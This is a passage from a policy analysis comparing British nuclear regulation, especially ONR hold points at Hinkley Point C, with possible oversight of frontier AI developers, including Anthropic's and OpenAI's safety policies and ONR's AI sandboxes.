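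LC22 would be harder to copy than it looks. A nuclear licensee makes a manageable number of changes to equipment whose functions it understands. A developer may change a model's filters or standing instructions far more often, and may not know which changes matter until it tests them. OpenAI plans lighter tests at certain points, including when it releases an updated model or suspects that the risks have changed. This saves effort, but it can miss a risky change that nobody suspected. Nuclear licensees categorise every change before the work starts, assuming the worst about safeguards. Developers could do the same, even if most changes ended up in the lowest category.

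The two systems differ most in how a company changes its arrangements. OpenAI's lawyers oversee revisions to the framework and decide which are needed to keep it adequate. The company presents material changes to the board committee and the directors of its Irish subsidiary for oversight, then publishes them with its reasons within 30 days of the update. Outsiders may therefore learn of a change up to a month after it takes effect. A nuclear licensee can also revise most of its arrangements without permission, but it needs ONR's approval to change any part that ONR has approved.

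### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary plan for managing the risks of increasingly capable models. In earlier versions, Anthropic pledged to pause development if adequate safeguards were not in place. It dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

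Anthropic's reason was competition. If one developer stops while its rivals continue, the rivals will still build the dangerous models and may take less care. The cautious developer also loses the revenue and the access to leading models that support its safety research. This argument has some force, because a pause by one company out of several might delay the most dangerous capabilities very little.

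The main criticism is that Anthropic removed the pledge for the situation in which it mattered most, a close race, when a company is most tempted to go ahead without adequate safeguards. Anthropic had also written, interpreted and withdrawn the promise itself, so nobody else could rely on it once it became hard to keep.

Under an approval power like ONR's, a regulator with no stake in the race would have weighed the case for dropping the pause clause and made the decision. If the regulator had already approved the clause as part of Anthropic's arrangements, Anthropic would have had to submit the new wording with its reasons, and the old clause would have remained binding until the regulator agreed to the change. The regulator could have kept the clause and accepted the rest of the rewrite, or found Anthropic's argument convincing and approved all of it.

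The same power would weaken Anthropic's argument from competition if it covered every leading developer. A regulator with a similar clause in each company's arrangements could refuse to let any of them proceed, and a company that paused would know that its domestic rivals faced the same rule. The regulator would have no power over developers in other countries, so Anthropic's argument would then depend on how close those foreign rivals were. A government may have better information about that than a company does.

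Approval could also lead developers to make vague pledges, or none, because an approved pledge would be hard to withdraw. Nuclear licensees have less room to do this because the conditions require adequate arrangements whether or not ONR approves them. An operator that left the difficult parts out of its emergency plan would already be in breach. SB 53 requires a developer to address certain subjects and follow what it publishes, but largely lets it decide how much risk to accept and when, if ever, it would stop. If a government let a regulator freeze developers' promises without first setting a standard for them, the developers that had promised least would be the least constrained.

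ONR's experience with emergency plans and operating rules suggests keeping any such power narrow. A regulator could approve the thresholds at which a developer must add safeguards, the safeguards themselves and the circumstances in which it must pause. The developer could then revise its test methods and internal procedures freely, subject to inspection. If the regulator approved the entire policy, it would have to process every correction to it. Developers revise these policies often, so inspectors would have less time to examine the models.

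## How a hold point is set, assessed and released

A company building a nuclear power station divides the work into stages, with hold points between them. At many hold points, the company decides for itself whether it is ready to continue. At those that matter most for safety, it also needs ONR's permission. A well-documented example is Hinkley Point C, a two-reactor station that the EDF-led company NNB GenCo is building in Somerset. ONR has published its inspectors' reasons for letting the company pour the first safety-related concrete, start the foundations of the first reactor and install that reactor's pressure vessel.

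### What the licence leaves open

In Britain, ONR can license a nuclear site before the safety case for building the plant is ready. To grant a licence, it requires a capable organisation with suitable procedures, a site justification report showing that the location is suitable, and a safety case adequate for that early stage. The pre-construction safety report, which explains why the design is safe enough to build, has to be ready only before nuclear construction starts. ONR then consents to the construction but does not approve the report. This differs from a common description, roughly the one Buhl and colleagues give, in which the regulator approves the safety case first and grants the licence afterwards.

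ONR's wording may have encouraged the mistake. In *The Processing of Licence Applications for New Nuclear Sites* (2022), ONR writes that it "must be satisfied with the safety case for the proposed installation" before it grants a licence. Later in the document, it tells its staff that they can use hold points under LC19 and LC21 to regulate parts of the technical case that the applicant has not fully developed by licensing. So the applicant has to satisfy ONR with the case as it stands at licensing and a schedule for producing the rest.

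Early licensing also brings ONR onto the site sooner. Until ONR grants the licence, HSE regulates health and safety while contractors clear the ground and put up ordinary buildings. At Hinkley Point C, ONR granted the licence in late 2012. It then assessed the station's 2012 pre-construction safety report, as it recorded in a progress report two years later. The company got consent for its first safety-related concrete only in March 2017.

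A government that copied this sequence could license an AI developer based on its organisation and procedures, before the developer had a model to show, and examine the safety case for each model at later hold points. The developer would not have to prove that a model is safe before training it, but the public could learn nothing about any particular model from the licence itself.

### Why ONR stops work before any radiation is present

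ONR puts holds on construction, and on early tests of plant that contains no radioactive material, even though wet concrete and a reactor without fuel pose no radiological hazard. It does this partly to stop the licensee from foreclosing options, which means building something that makes a safer design impossible or very expensive later.

The duty to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable depends on cost, which makes early choices more important. Suppose, with invented figures, that a wider service tunnel would bring a safety benefit worth £5 million. Widening it on the drawings costs £1 million, so the licensee must do it. Once there are buildings above the tunnel, the same change costs £100 million. The licensee can then argue that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and may well be right. ONR calls this a "reverse" risk argument. A hold before construction lets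 inspectors ask for the wider tunnel while the law still requires it.

The first safety-related structures at Hinkley Point C were the "technical galleries", mostly underground concrete tunnels that carry cooling water, gases and electricity to the two reactors and other buildings. ONR (2017) considered them relatively simple to build, but they fixed the positions of other buildings and limited the size of what could run through them. Inspectors therefore checked whether the cooling pipes could carry a higher flow if later analysis called for one, and whether the galleries had room for the pipes and cables and for people to maintain them. ONR also examined ventilation changes for buildings that the company had not yet started. A larger ventilation system might have needed a larger building, and the galleries would already have fixed where that building could go.

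The next big pour, for the common raft, fixed much more of the design. The raft is a cross-shaped slab of reinforced concrete that supports the first reactor building, its fuel building and four buildings for electrical and safety equipment. It covers about 6,800 square metres and is typically four metres thick under the reactor. According to ONR (2018), the concrete structures set permanent limits on strength, space and access, and on how the buildings would respond to an earthquake.

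NNB GenCo had not finished the detailed design when it applied to pour the raft. It was using what ONR called a decoupling approach, in which engineers confirm some of the inputs to the design only after construction. Inspectors accepted that pouring the concrete might rule out some improvements, judged the risk small enough and recorded the uncertain areas for follow-up. This kind of hold makes the company identify which parts of the design it is about to lock in, and lets ONR object before they become harder to change, but it doesn't guarantee that every safer option stays open.

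### Primary and derived powers

ONR can impose a hold using primary powers, which are written into the licence conditions, or derived powers, which come from the licensee's own arrangements.

ONR has six primary powers: specification, consent, approval, direction, agreement and notification. To create a hold, it usually specifies that the licensee needs its consent before starting a stage, and it later releases the hold by consenting. It can also direct the licensee to stop work or, during commissioning, notify the licensee not to go on to the next stage. Approval and agreement serve other purposes, such as freezing a procedure or suspending an operating rule. ONR exercises each power in a formal document called a licence instrument, and a licensee that disobeys one commits an offence.

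ONR finds primary powers inflexible and often unnecessary, so many licensees write into their procedures for construction, commissioning, modification, decommissioning or reorganisation that certain activities will wait until ONR releases them. For the more significant activities, ONR usually responds with a licence instrument recording its agreement (a different power from the primary power also called "agreement"). If the licensee's arrangements allow it, ONR can release lesser activities by letter or email, in one of its own reports, or in the minutes of a meeting with the licensee that has a quorum. ONR calls these lighter holds "enhanced implementation management and control".

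| Kind of hold | Source of the power | How ONR releases it | Where ONR records its reasons | Example at Hinkley Point C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary power | Licence conditions | Licence instrument giving consent | Project assessment report | First safety-related concrete, 2017 |
| Derived power, formal | Licensee's arrangements | Licence instrument, usually an agreement | Project assessment report | Start of the pumping station, 2018 |
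| Derived power, lighter | Licensee's arrangements | Letter, email, minutes or report | Shorter decision record | Reactor vessel leaving the factory, 2022 |

ONR can also receive a safety submission "for information only". It then tells the licensee that it intends to take no formal action, and the licensee goes ahead under its own procedures. Inspectors still know what the licensee is doing and can intervene if something worries them.

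Derived powers have no statutory basis. They are administrative arrangements that the licensee offers and ONR accepts, and they work because ONR keeps all its primary powers. If a licensee went past a derived hold, ONR would consider imposing the same restriction with a primary power or taking other enforcement action. The licensee might also have broken the licence condition by not following its own arrangements. Most licensees have little reason to ignore a derived hold, because the arrangements give them a quicker process and they can update them as circumstances change, after consulting ONR. A licensee that offered no derived powers could expect ONR to use its primary powers more often.

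An AI developer could promise an outside evaluator not to release a model until the evaluator was satisfied, but the promise would have no legal backing. A government that wanted the flexibility of derived powers would first have to legislate for primary powers, even if it expected to use them rarely.

### Choosing the hold points

ONR starts from the licensee's own safety categories and generally places hold points only on activities in the highest category. It may intervene in lower-category activities if inspectors think the licensee has put an activity in too low a category, or if minor preparatory work could rule out a safer option.

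For a large project, the licensee proposes hold points in advance, with the scope of each one and the documents it will submit. ONR accepts these or adds others. It then chooses which power to use for each, taking into account the hazard, the complexity and novelty of the work, the safety margins, how much depends on people acting correctly, and the licensee's record. ONR and the licensee also agree how ONR will release each hold and what the licensee must show first. On a new nuclear site, ONR typically places holds at the first structural concrete for a safety-related building, during commissioning (including the arrival of fuel), and before the reactor first sustains a chain reaction.

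NNB GenCo listed its own hold points for Hinkley Point C. ONR picked out two in the early construction of the first reactor unit, the first safety-related concrete and the common raft, where bad design or workmanship could significantly increase the risk from the finished plant. In October 2016, after taking legal advice on the wording, ONR specified under LC19 that the company needed its consent for both.

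ONR then added a hold between them. It expected a long gap before the raft, so in late 2016 it decided to use a derived power over the start of the pumping station. In its assessment, ONR examined the company's readiness for the pumping station, its control of its contractors and its progress towards the larger job. ONR gave its agreement in July 2018.

ONR's *Reports related to decision to grant licence* also lists a hold, specified under the company's arrangements, on the start of bulk mechanical, electrical and ventilation work in the first unit. This phase changed the kind of work on site, and Nuclear Engineering International reported that the phase would bring the workforce to 4,000. The company did not need a new licence to begin, but it had to give ONR evidence that it was ready.

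More than three years were due to pass between the licence and the first concrete, so ONR and the company agreed to rehearse the procedure before the first real hold point. ONR completed this trial assessment in December 2014. It made clear that the trial neither permitted nor constrained anything, but its inspectors identified several weaknesses with more than two years left to fix them. Among other things, they wanted the company to show that it could start the concrete work safely while parts of the reactor design were still changing.

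### From the company's committee to ONR's consent

ONR advises licensees to allow about three months for a permissioning decision, though this varies with the scope and quality of the submission. Licensees should send the submission to ONR only after it has passed their last internal committee. If time is short, inspectors may read a nearly final draft, but ONR tells them not to give formal feedback on it. Such feedback could distort the licensee's own review and leave ONR judging a case it had helped to write.

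NNB GenCo drew up 92 actions to complete before it would release its own hold on the first concrete at Hinkley Point C. They covered the safety case, staffing, records, quality control, contractors and the state of the site. The company's internal assurance team, which is independent of the people running the project, added nine more. The nuclear safety committee considered the evidence on 2 November 2016, and the company's hold point panel did so two days later. The board endorsed the release on 30 November, subject to a list of unfinished actions, and the company asked ONR for consent on 16 December.

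The company submitted the evidence for its readiness, the list of unfinished actions and the assurance team's findings. It cited the 2012 pre-construction safety report and the committee's minutes in support. The 2012 report was out of date by then, and the company did not expect to submit its replacement until July 2017, so it also relied on a separate construction safety justification that covered only the galleries. ONR was willing to consent to the galleries on that basis because it had a separate hold on the raft, for which the replacement report would be essential.

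Specialists in each discipline assess a sample of the case, focusing on the most important parts. ONR organised its work on the first concrete under five themes: the design and safety case, the organisation, compliance with the licence conditions, conventional and fire safety, and security and safeguards. The review of the organisation had 17 strands, from training to the company's oversight of its suppliers.

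The first version of the construction safety justification satisfied most of the specialists, but inspectors in three disciplines concluded that it did not support consent: external hazards (such as earthquakes and floods), civil engineering, and radioactive waste and decommissioning. They raised formal issues, the company supplied further justification, and each specialist confirmed that the company had addressed the issues adequately. ONR also checked matters left over from its generic design assessment, an earlier review of the reactor design that did not depend on the site. That review had produced 716 findings for a future operator to resolve, and ONR had marked 42 of them for the first concrete.

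Inspectors may also visit the site to see whether the company is following its procedures. ONR calls this a readiness inspection. For a lighter hold, this inspection can be enough, without a separate technical assessment, for instance if the work closely resembles something ONR has already allowed. For novel or high-hazard work, ONR would not normally rely on inspection alone.

The lead inspector combines the specialists' conclusions in a project assessment report, which recommends a decision and gives the reasons. Another inspector checks the report and the draft licence instrument, a senior inspector decides whether to accept the report, and someone with delegated authority signs the instrument. At Hinkley Point C, the company confirmed on 20 February 2017 that it had completed its last actions, and the lead inspector finished a first draft of the report four days later. ONR accepted the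 report on 2 March and issued its consent that month, about three months after the request.

The consent covered only the galleries. In NucNet's *UK regulator gives first consent for start of Hinkley Point C construction*, Mike Finnerty, then ONR's deputy chief nuclear inspector, stressed that it did not cover all elements of construction and that ONR had set further holds.

### Contentious decisions

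ONR has an additional procedure for exceptional cases. It can apply when a decision would temporarily increase risk in order to reduce it in the long run. For example, workers at an old waste store may have to disturb unstable material to move it somewhere safer. The procedure can also apply when ONR expects media attention or a serious challenge from the licensee.

Before accepting the project assessment report, the senior inspector sends it, unsigned, to at least two colleagues, including another senior inspector and someone independent of the project. Each has about five working days to state in writing whether they support the decision, and why. To guard against groupthink, ONR does not let them confer or see each other's answers until all have replied. Every colleague consulted must support the decision. If they cannot agree, the divisional director may convene a panel to discuss it.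 If the decision still lacks support, the senior inspector rejects the report and asks ONR staff or the licensee for more work.

Everyone consulted works for ONR. The procedure may catch a weak argument or an inspector who has grown too close to a project, but it offers less protection against errors that the whole organisation would overlook.

### A light hold and then a heavy one

ONR can increase its control as a project goes on, and it did this for the first reactor pressure vessel at Hinkley Point C. The vessel is a steel container, about 13 metres long and weighing almost 500 tonnes, that will hold the reactor's fuel. The design does not provide for its failure, because nobody could show that the consequences would be tolerable. The safety case therefore depends on very strong evidence, much of it from manufacture and testing, that the vessel will not fail.

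The vessel left its factory in France in November 2022 under one of ONR's lighter holds, with NNB GenCo listing 20 open points to resolve later. ONR used a primary power for the installation, specifying in July 2023 that the company would need its consent. Moving an empty vessel into a building could injure workers or damage equipment, but it involves no radiation. In ONR's *LC 19(4) Consent* (2025), the lead inspector acknowledged that these risks alone would probably not have justified a licence instrument.

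ONR had other reasons for using a licence instrument. The company had not finished some of the work needed to support its claims about the vessel's strength. There had been quality problems at the factory, and irregularities in the records of Japan Steel Works, a supplier of forgings for the nuclear industry. ONR also wanted to publish the basis for its confidence in such an important component, and a licence instrument would come with a public report. A lighter hold would have given inspectors similar practical control, but less information would have been published.

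In April and June 2023, the company's panel and nuclear safety committee discussed what it had to achieve. The panel reviewed the evidence at two meetings in July and August 2024, and the committee spent 90 minutes on it that September. ONR sent observers to the second panel meeting and to the committee meeting. The company requested consent in October.

By then the company had dealt with 14 of the 20 open points. ONR accepted that the other six could wait until a later stage of commissioning, when the company would run the plant hot. ONR had also agreed to defer 15 of the 64 findings from the generic design assessment that were originally due by installation, because the company had scheduled the relevant work for later. Inspectors found a new shortfall in the analysis of the "safe ends", short pieces welded to the vessel's nozzles at the factory, but judged it minor and did not require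 the company to resolve it first.

Inspectors had already followed up problems on site with the ring that supports the vessel. Contractors had cut reinforcing bars in the concrete to make the ring fit, and ONR spent months finding out what had happened before it was satisfied with the company's response. In July 2024, its inspectors also examined the commissioning of the reactor building's crane, whose girders would carry the lifting gear.

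The lead inspector recommended consent, although 12 of the company's own actions were still open when it applied. ONR planned to sign the licence instrument only about a week before the move, and the company committed to report as it completed each action. ONR could therefore finish its assessment while keeping control over the last few actions.

A hold does not require the company to finish everything. Some of the deferrals were unavoidable because some tests can only be done once the vessel is installed. But each deferral moves work to a later stage, when changes cost more and the pressure to start generating electricity is greater. ONR tracks the open items and can insist on them at later holds. The method would be much weaker with only one or two holds, because anything deferred past the last one would depend on ordinary inspection.

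### Refusals and delays

Inspectors recommended consent at all three of these primary-power holds. This could mean that ONR rarely finds a reason to refuse, that licensees fix the problems first, or that they don't apply until they expect to succeed.

The record at Hinkley Point C fits the second explanation better, at least for the early holds. Inspectors from three disciplines rejected the first justification for the galleries. When the company later submitted the full pre-construction safety report, ONR concluded that the company's future safety cases needed substantial improvement. It required a strategy for them, and an outline of how the company would carry it out, before the raft could go ahead. The company also had to write a separate report on the raft and the buildings above it, because the full report did not contain enough evidence to justify the pour. In March 2018, inspectors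 examined how the company was preparing its safety case for offshore works and found its procedures adequate.

The formal decision on the raft then came very quickly. The first draft of ONR's report dates from 10 October 2018. The company's board approved the release of the hold on 2 November, the company requested consent that month, and ONR accepted the final report on 7 November. ONR had evidently done nearly all the assessment before the request arrived, so little remained that could have led to a refusal. This saves time, but outsiders who count refusals will miss most of the occasions when ONR made the company do more work.

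The longest wait at Hinkley Point C was the more than four years between the licence and the first concrete. The project was mainly waiting for a final investment decision rather than for ONR, as ONR explained in 2014. ONR found that the company had submitted little new safety case material in the meantime. The government gave its final go-ahead in September 2016, and the company asked for consent three months later.

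If an AI regulator never refused to release a hold point, the public likewise could not tell whether developers were submitting good evidence or the regulator was accepting whatever they submitted. The regulator could help by publishing what its inspectors thought of the first submission as well as the last. ONR did this for the galleries, though only in two paragraphs of a 37-page report.

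## How inspectors and operators deal with each other between decisions

ONR could decide quickly on the common raft at Hinkley Point C because its inspectors had followed the work long before the company formally asked for consent. Such contact starts before a company applies for a licence and continues for as long as it holds one. ONR has written guidance on much of this contact, including when inspectors should withhold their opinions.

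### Before the licence

A company that wants to build a reactor in Britain can ask for early engagement, a voluntary procedure that ONR runs with the environmental regulators for England and Wales. DESNZ first checks the company, which must also agree to pay for the regulators' time.

As ONR describes it, the procedure begins with a one-day meeting. The company presents its technology and plans, and the regulators explain which approvals it will need, how it could get them and where the project looks risky. They also judge whether the company is ready for more detailed talks. If it is, the two sides can hold up to ten technical workshops on agreed subjects. The company can also submit up to six short reports for a preliminary design review, choosing the parts of the design that worry it most or on which it most wants the regulators' view. The limits presumably protect ONR as well, since its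 limited number of inspectors have to fit these requests around their other work.

The company comes away with advice but no verdict. ONR does not intend these talks to indicate whether a licence application would succeed.

ONR then draws up a plan for pre-application advice, covering about 45 topics under five headings: the site and compliance with the licence conditions, the safety of the design, the organisation, security and safeguards, and legal and land matters. Early on, ONR advises on basic tasks such as finding a site and building up a competent organisation. It opens more topics as the application gets closer, tells the company how it is progressing, and encourages it to apply once both agree that the company is ready. Applicants should also ask ONR to check their documents before submitting them.

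ONR can still refuse. The company then has no statutory right of appeal, though it can ask ONR to review how it reached the decision, or go to court. A company that has followed all this advice should rarely be refused, which is another reason why the number of refusals is a poor measure of how strict ONR is.

### Generic design assessment

Reactor designers usually hope to build the same design at several sites, so ONR offers a generic design assessment, which the Hinkley Point C reactor went through. The assessment is voluntary and has up to three steps, each more detailed than the last. If the design passes all three, ONR issues a design acceptance confirmation and the Environment Agency, the environmental regulator for England, issues a similar statement.

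A designer can also stop after two steps. ONR then issues a statement of what it examined, which problems remain and how confident it is that the design could be suitable for Britain. ONR still requires the detailed work of the third step before it permits any construction that matters for nuclear safety.

The assessment assumes a range of site conditions, such as the strength of earthquake the plant might have to withstand. If the actual site falls outside that range, the licence applicant has to do more analysis or change the design. ONR generally treats its conclusions as valid for ten years, as long as the design and the relevant standards do not change substantially.

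A company may apply for a site licence before its design has completed this assessment, or without using it. ONR ranks the routes by risk, which it describes as mainly commercial. A company that completes all three steps first runs the lowest risk. One that has had only a limited preliminary review runs a high risk, because it cannot tell how long ONR will take to accept the design. ONR will not accept a company into licensing unless its design has been reviewed or it plans to start a review early in the process. The standards are the same on every route, but a company that postpones the review finds out later whether its design meets them.

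A similar review could suit an AI model that many other companies build products on. The regulator could assess the model once, for a stated range of uses, and leave each company to justify any use outside that range. The regulator could not promise that its conclusions would last ten years, because developers may retrain or replace a model within months. Each new version would need at least a check on what had changed.

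### After the licence

Once a site has a licence, ONR nominates safety and security inspectors for it. The time they spend on the site depends on its hazards, but unlike American resident inspectors, they do not work there full time. ONR and the licensee also meet regularly at several levels of seniority. A lead inspector usually discusses an upcoming request at the working-level meetings, which ONR calls Level 4.

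ONR also considers it good practice for a licensee to keep a schedule of proposed hold points for the whole site. For each activity, the schedule lists the person accountable, the documents ONR will receive, the progress of the submission, and the date by which the licensee wants the hold released. ONR can then see, for example, that three projects will all need a civil engineer in the same month.

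Suppose the company replacing the controllers on its backup cooling pumps expects to ask for consent next spring. At a meeting in the autumn, the lead inspector would find out what the company plans to change, what could go wrong, what evidence it is producing and when it will submit the case. The inspector might then ask a software specialist to get to know the project, perhaps by watching tests at the factory. If the company had not properly compared digital controllers with the alternatives, or was about to do preparatory work that would rule one out, the inspector should raise it then, while the company can still easily change its plans. Inspectors can enter this advice in ONR's casework system, where the licensee can read it.

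### When contact does harm

ONR also warns its inspectors against engaging with licensees too early or too often, or routinely attending meetings in large numbers. This distracts the licensee. It can also weaken the licensee's internal checks, compromise ONR's independence and make the licensee think ONR has accepted an immature proposal.

The licensee's own reviewers are supposed to find the faults in a safety case before ONR receives it. If inspectors have already commented on an early version, those reviewers may assume ONR has dealt with the hard questions, or hesitate to challenge something an inspector seemed to like. If an inspector reads a draft and raises no objection, a project manager may also take this as approval and order the equipment.

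ONR therefore tells inspectors to hold meetings for specific purposes agreed in advance, and to give no formal feedback on draft submissions.

The rule on drafts applies only to a submission that the licensee's own people are still deciding whether to approve. ONR comments on design reports during early engagement and generic design assessment, and checks application documents before the company submits them. Inspectors can also warn a licensee early that its approach departs from good practice. Even where the rule applies, it is hard to follow in conversation. An inspector who asks why nobody has analysed a certain software fault has told the company something about its draft, even if the question doesn't count as formal feedback.

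An AI regulator would probably find it even harder to keep its assessment separate from the developer's internal review. If a developer wanted to release a model within weeks of finishing it, both sides would be tempted to save time by merging them, and the model would then get one review instead of two.

### Two experiments with AI in nuclear plants

A company with an unfamiliar technology benefits most from talking to the regulator early, because neither has much established good practice to rely on. ONR has twice explored the use of AI in nuclear plants through a regulatory sandbox, in which regulators and companies work through a realistic proposal together without any formal decision depending on it.

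ONR and the Environment Agency ran the pilot in 2023 and published the results in *Regulators' Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)*, a report named after the government fund that supported the work. EDF Energy, Sellafield, Rolls-Royce, several universities and regulators from other industries contributed. An industry body paid Adelard, a consultancy, to prepare mock safety cases for two uses of AI. One system would help decide which parts of a plant to inspect for defects. The other would help control robot arms handling highly radioactive material in a sealed cabinet called a glovebox, either by blocking an operator's dangerous movements or by running the arms itself under supervision.

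Participants began with a workshop on both mock cases, then picked four difficult topics from each to examine in depth. For each topic, they asked which claims the company would have to make, whether it could get the evidence for them, and whether any gap would prevent the system from being used at all. They found that groups of about 15 worked best.

Participants concluded that nobody could yet credibly quantify the reliability of an AI component. Where its failure could do serious harm, designers should assume that it will fail and make the rest of the system safe anyway. To justify letting the robot arms work autonomously, for example, a company would replace the glovebox with a container strong enough to withstand the hardest blow the arms could deliver. Participants also wanted companies to introduce AI in phases, starting with an advisory role and with systems of no safety significance.

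They recommended locking the algorithm so that it could not keep learning in use. Continued learning would in effect modify the plant without anyone classifying the changes first, which might be difficult to reconcile with ONR's guidance on LC22 (modifications) and LC24 (operating instructions).

A later project ran from September 2025 to March 2026, with money from a government fund for AI regulation. According to ONR, more than 20 people from ten organisations took part, including staff from four nuclear companies, which brought AI applications they were considering. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes three tasks. In each, a model would learn from labelled examples to do one job and would not keep learning after installation.

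| Task | What the AI would do | Other protection | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting welds | Sort radiographs into those with unacceptable defects and those it clears | A radiographer reviews every serious defect and a sample of the cleared images | Target: 90% probability of detecting serious defects, the current industry standard |
| Handling radioactive sludge | Estimate from video how runny the sludge is | Qualified staff decide how far to fill each container | Target: correct on at least two drops in every three |
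| Sorting waste | Identify particular items by sight | A conventional detector checks their radioactivity | About 80% detection so far |

The weld example shows how much depends on the arrangements around the model. Suppose 20 welds have serious defects and the AI finds 90% of them, wrongly clearing the other two. If the radiographer rechecks one cleared image in ten, both bad welds will probably get through. Human inspectors work to the same detection standard, so the AI would not necessarily miss more than they do. But the company would have to show that the AI meets the standard, and good manufacturers produce so few bad welds that there may not be enough real examples to train it on. Participants discussed whether to use data from other applications or artificial images instead.

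They also considered what happens after installation. A change in the images or other data reaching the model can make earlier test results unreliable, even if the model hasn't changed. The company therefore has to decide in advance which changes call for new tests. To do this, it needs enough information from its suppliers, who may regard their training data as a trade secret.

ONR found no fundamental reason why the proposals could not fit its existing rules, but said the safety of each would depend on its detailed design. It also concluded that goal-setting rules accommodate new technology better than detailed ones, which have to wait for standards to mature. This conclusion may be right, but the project was not a demanding test of it. Its stated aim was to speed up the use of AI, the companies wanted to use it, and ONR was assessing its own framework. The models were also small and fixed,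 and ONR recognises that their results are easier to check than those of generative AI. Research that ONR commissioned, also published in April 2026, was less encouraging and found no suitable way yet to assure the safety of AI whose failure would have significant consequences. It did conclude that a wide range of uses was possible if companies combined AI with other technology.

The sandboxes are better evidence for the procedure than for the rules. A mock safety case for one specific use gave people something definite to criticise and revealed gaps before anyone had built the system. A regulator and a frontier developer could do the same with a mock case for a planned model. The engineering advice would be harder to apply, because a robot's designer can put a strong container around it, but a frontier developer's customers may connect its model to systems the developer never sees.

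ONR kept both sandboxes separate from its formal decisions. It does not treat the findings as a regulatory position, and it says an independent team will assess any real application. ONR reported as a success that the later sandbox had led companies to explore more ambitious uses than they had first proposed. The separation matters because an inspector who had encouraged a company to be bolder might find it awkward to reject the company's application. An AI regulator could do the same if it had enough specialists for two teams.

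ONR funded both sandboxes with money it won in government competitions, and it concluded that this might not support future projects when the industry needs them. It is considering, among other options, having the industry pay, in which case companies might also agree among themselves which technologies the regulator should explore first.

### The case that the system is slow and costly

All this contact takes scarce experts' time, and the companies pay for much of it. In 2025, the government set up a Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce to find out whether regulation was making nuclear projects unnecessarily slow and expensive. John Fingleton, an economist who had run the Office of Fair Trading, led its five members.

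In its interim report, the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025) found British nuclear regulation generally effective at securing safety. People praised the goal-setting rules for their adaptability and regarded the regulators as experts, but saw the system as unnecessarily slow, inefficient and costly. The Taskforce had met a wide range of experts and visited several sites, which is a good way to learn what frustrates people in the industry but not to measure how much of a project's cost comes from regulation.

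The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's final report, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), came out in November with 47 recommendations and a call for a "radical reset". It describes projects that answer to several regulators, as many as eight in defence, with none in the lead. It also criticises laws that put process ahead of outcomes, and government departments that are slow to decide. Most of these problems would remain even if ONR's dealings with every licensee were exemplary, because they come from the number of public bodies involved and the laws they apply.

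The Taskforce also found that regulators often make overly cautious and expensive decisions, out of proportion to the risk. The British method of setting goals could encourage this. A licensee has to reduce risk until further measures would be grossly disproportionate, but it cannot be sure it has done enough until an inspector agrees. If delay costs more than an extra safeguard, the company may offer the safeguard just to settle the matter, and the inspector has little reason to refuse it. With a detailed rulebook, the company would at least know when it could stop. Frequent meetings might help the company learn early what the inspector will accept, or they might give the inspector more chances to ask for something.

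Hinkley Point C shows how hard it is to tell who caused a delay. The longest wait there was mainly for an investment decision, not for ONR. The company might blame regulation for the extra safety case work that ONR required before the raft, while ONR could reasonably blame a weak submission.

The Taskforce wanted a Commission for Nuclear Regulation to act as a single decision-maker across the regulators, planners and other approval bodies (Browne Jacobson, *Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce report*, 2025). It also wanted clearer guidance on how much risk is tolerable and what counts as a proportionate response.

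The government responded on 13 March 2026 in a statement to the UK Parliament. It accepted that the system was "fragmented, slow, and overly cautious" (*Government Response to the Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, 2026). It also accepted all 47 recommendations, although a lawyer's commentary notes that this was in principle (Minhinick, *Building our nuclear nation*, 2026). The government would immediately put one lead regulator in place for nuclear projects (Nuclear Engineering International, *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*). It expected to complete all the reforms by the end of 2027, though this depends on the timetable for legislation (World Nuclear News, *UK implementing nuclear regulatory review recommendations*, 2026).

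Some changes do not need an Act of Parliament. DESNZ has issued nine principles on how to apply the duty to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable, and a similar duty in environmental law. Government, regulators and industry wrote them together. The principles could reduce the pressure to keep adding safeguards if inspectors and licensees both rely on them when they disagree about whether a measure is worth its cost.

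ONR (2026) welcomed the response, saying it had worked closely with the Taskforce and would support the timely delivery of nuclear projects while keeping to its core mission of protecting society. The trade union Prospect also wanted quick action, and titled its reply to the final report *Time to stop talking and start acting* (2025).

The Nuclear Industry Association, which represents companies in the sector, was enthusiastic. It particularly wanted legislation to let the regulator take account of national security, energy security and the target of net zero emissions. The argument is that delay also harms people, because a nuclear station that opens two years late leaves the country burning gas for longer. A regulator that considers only nuclear safety may never count that harm.

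The argument against having ONR weigh energy security is that the licensee and the government already have strong reasons to press for speed, while ONR's inspectors are there to concentrate on safety. Suppose an inspector wants three more months to investigate doubtful welds. At present, the inspector has to justify the delay by the risk from the welds. If ONR also had to consider energy security, the company could argue that the country needed the electricity, and the inspector would have to compare that need with the risk without being an expert in energy policy. It might be better for ministers to set the general balance in law and leave inspectors to apply it, since voters can hold ministers responsible for the choice.

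A government setting up an AI regulator would have to make the same choice. Developers often argue that holding back a model would help foreign rivals, and some would certainly say so while the regulator was deciding whether to release a hold.

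## Whether frontier AI risk arises at identifiable stages

Hold points reduce risk only if danger rises at or soon after a moment that people can identify in advance, and if someone can stop the work at that moment. A hold point in the wrong place does little good, even if the regulator firmly resists pressure to release it.

### Why reactors suit hold points

Until fuel arrives, a new nuclear power station has only the ordinary dangers of a building site. Fresh uranium fuel is only weakly radioactive, but enough of it in the wrong arrangement could start a chain reaction, so its delivery makes a nuclear accident possible for the first time. The risk jumps again after first criticality, when the reactor first sustains a chain reaction. Once the reactor runs at power, intensely radioactive products build up in the fuel and keep producing heat after shutdown, at first about 6% of the reactor's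 full output. A loss of cooling that would have been harmless a few weeks earlier can now melt the fuel.

Both steps are good places for a hold because somebody has to decide to take them and their dates are scheduled. Waiting is safe, because the fuel can stay at the factory and the operators can leave the control rods in. Engineers also understand the physics well enough to predict what each step will change. ONR can therefore expect a safety case to explain, before each hazard exists, how the company will control it.

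Under ONR's guidance, how a nuclear project is divided into stages depends partly on the type of facility, precedent, and the needs of the regulator and the company, and a complex plant may benefit from finer divisions. Not every stage therefore coincides with a jump in danger. AI development would likewise not need a natural boundary at every hold, as long as there were enough points at which danger is about to rise and a person still has to decide whether to continue.

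### AI development, stage by stage

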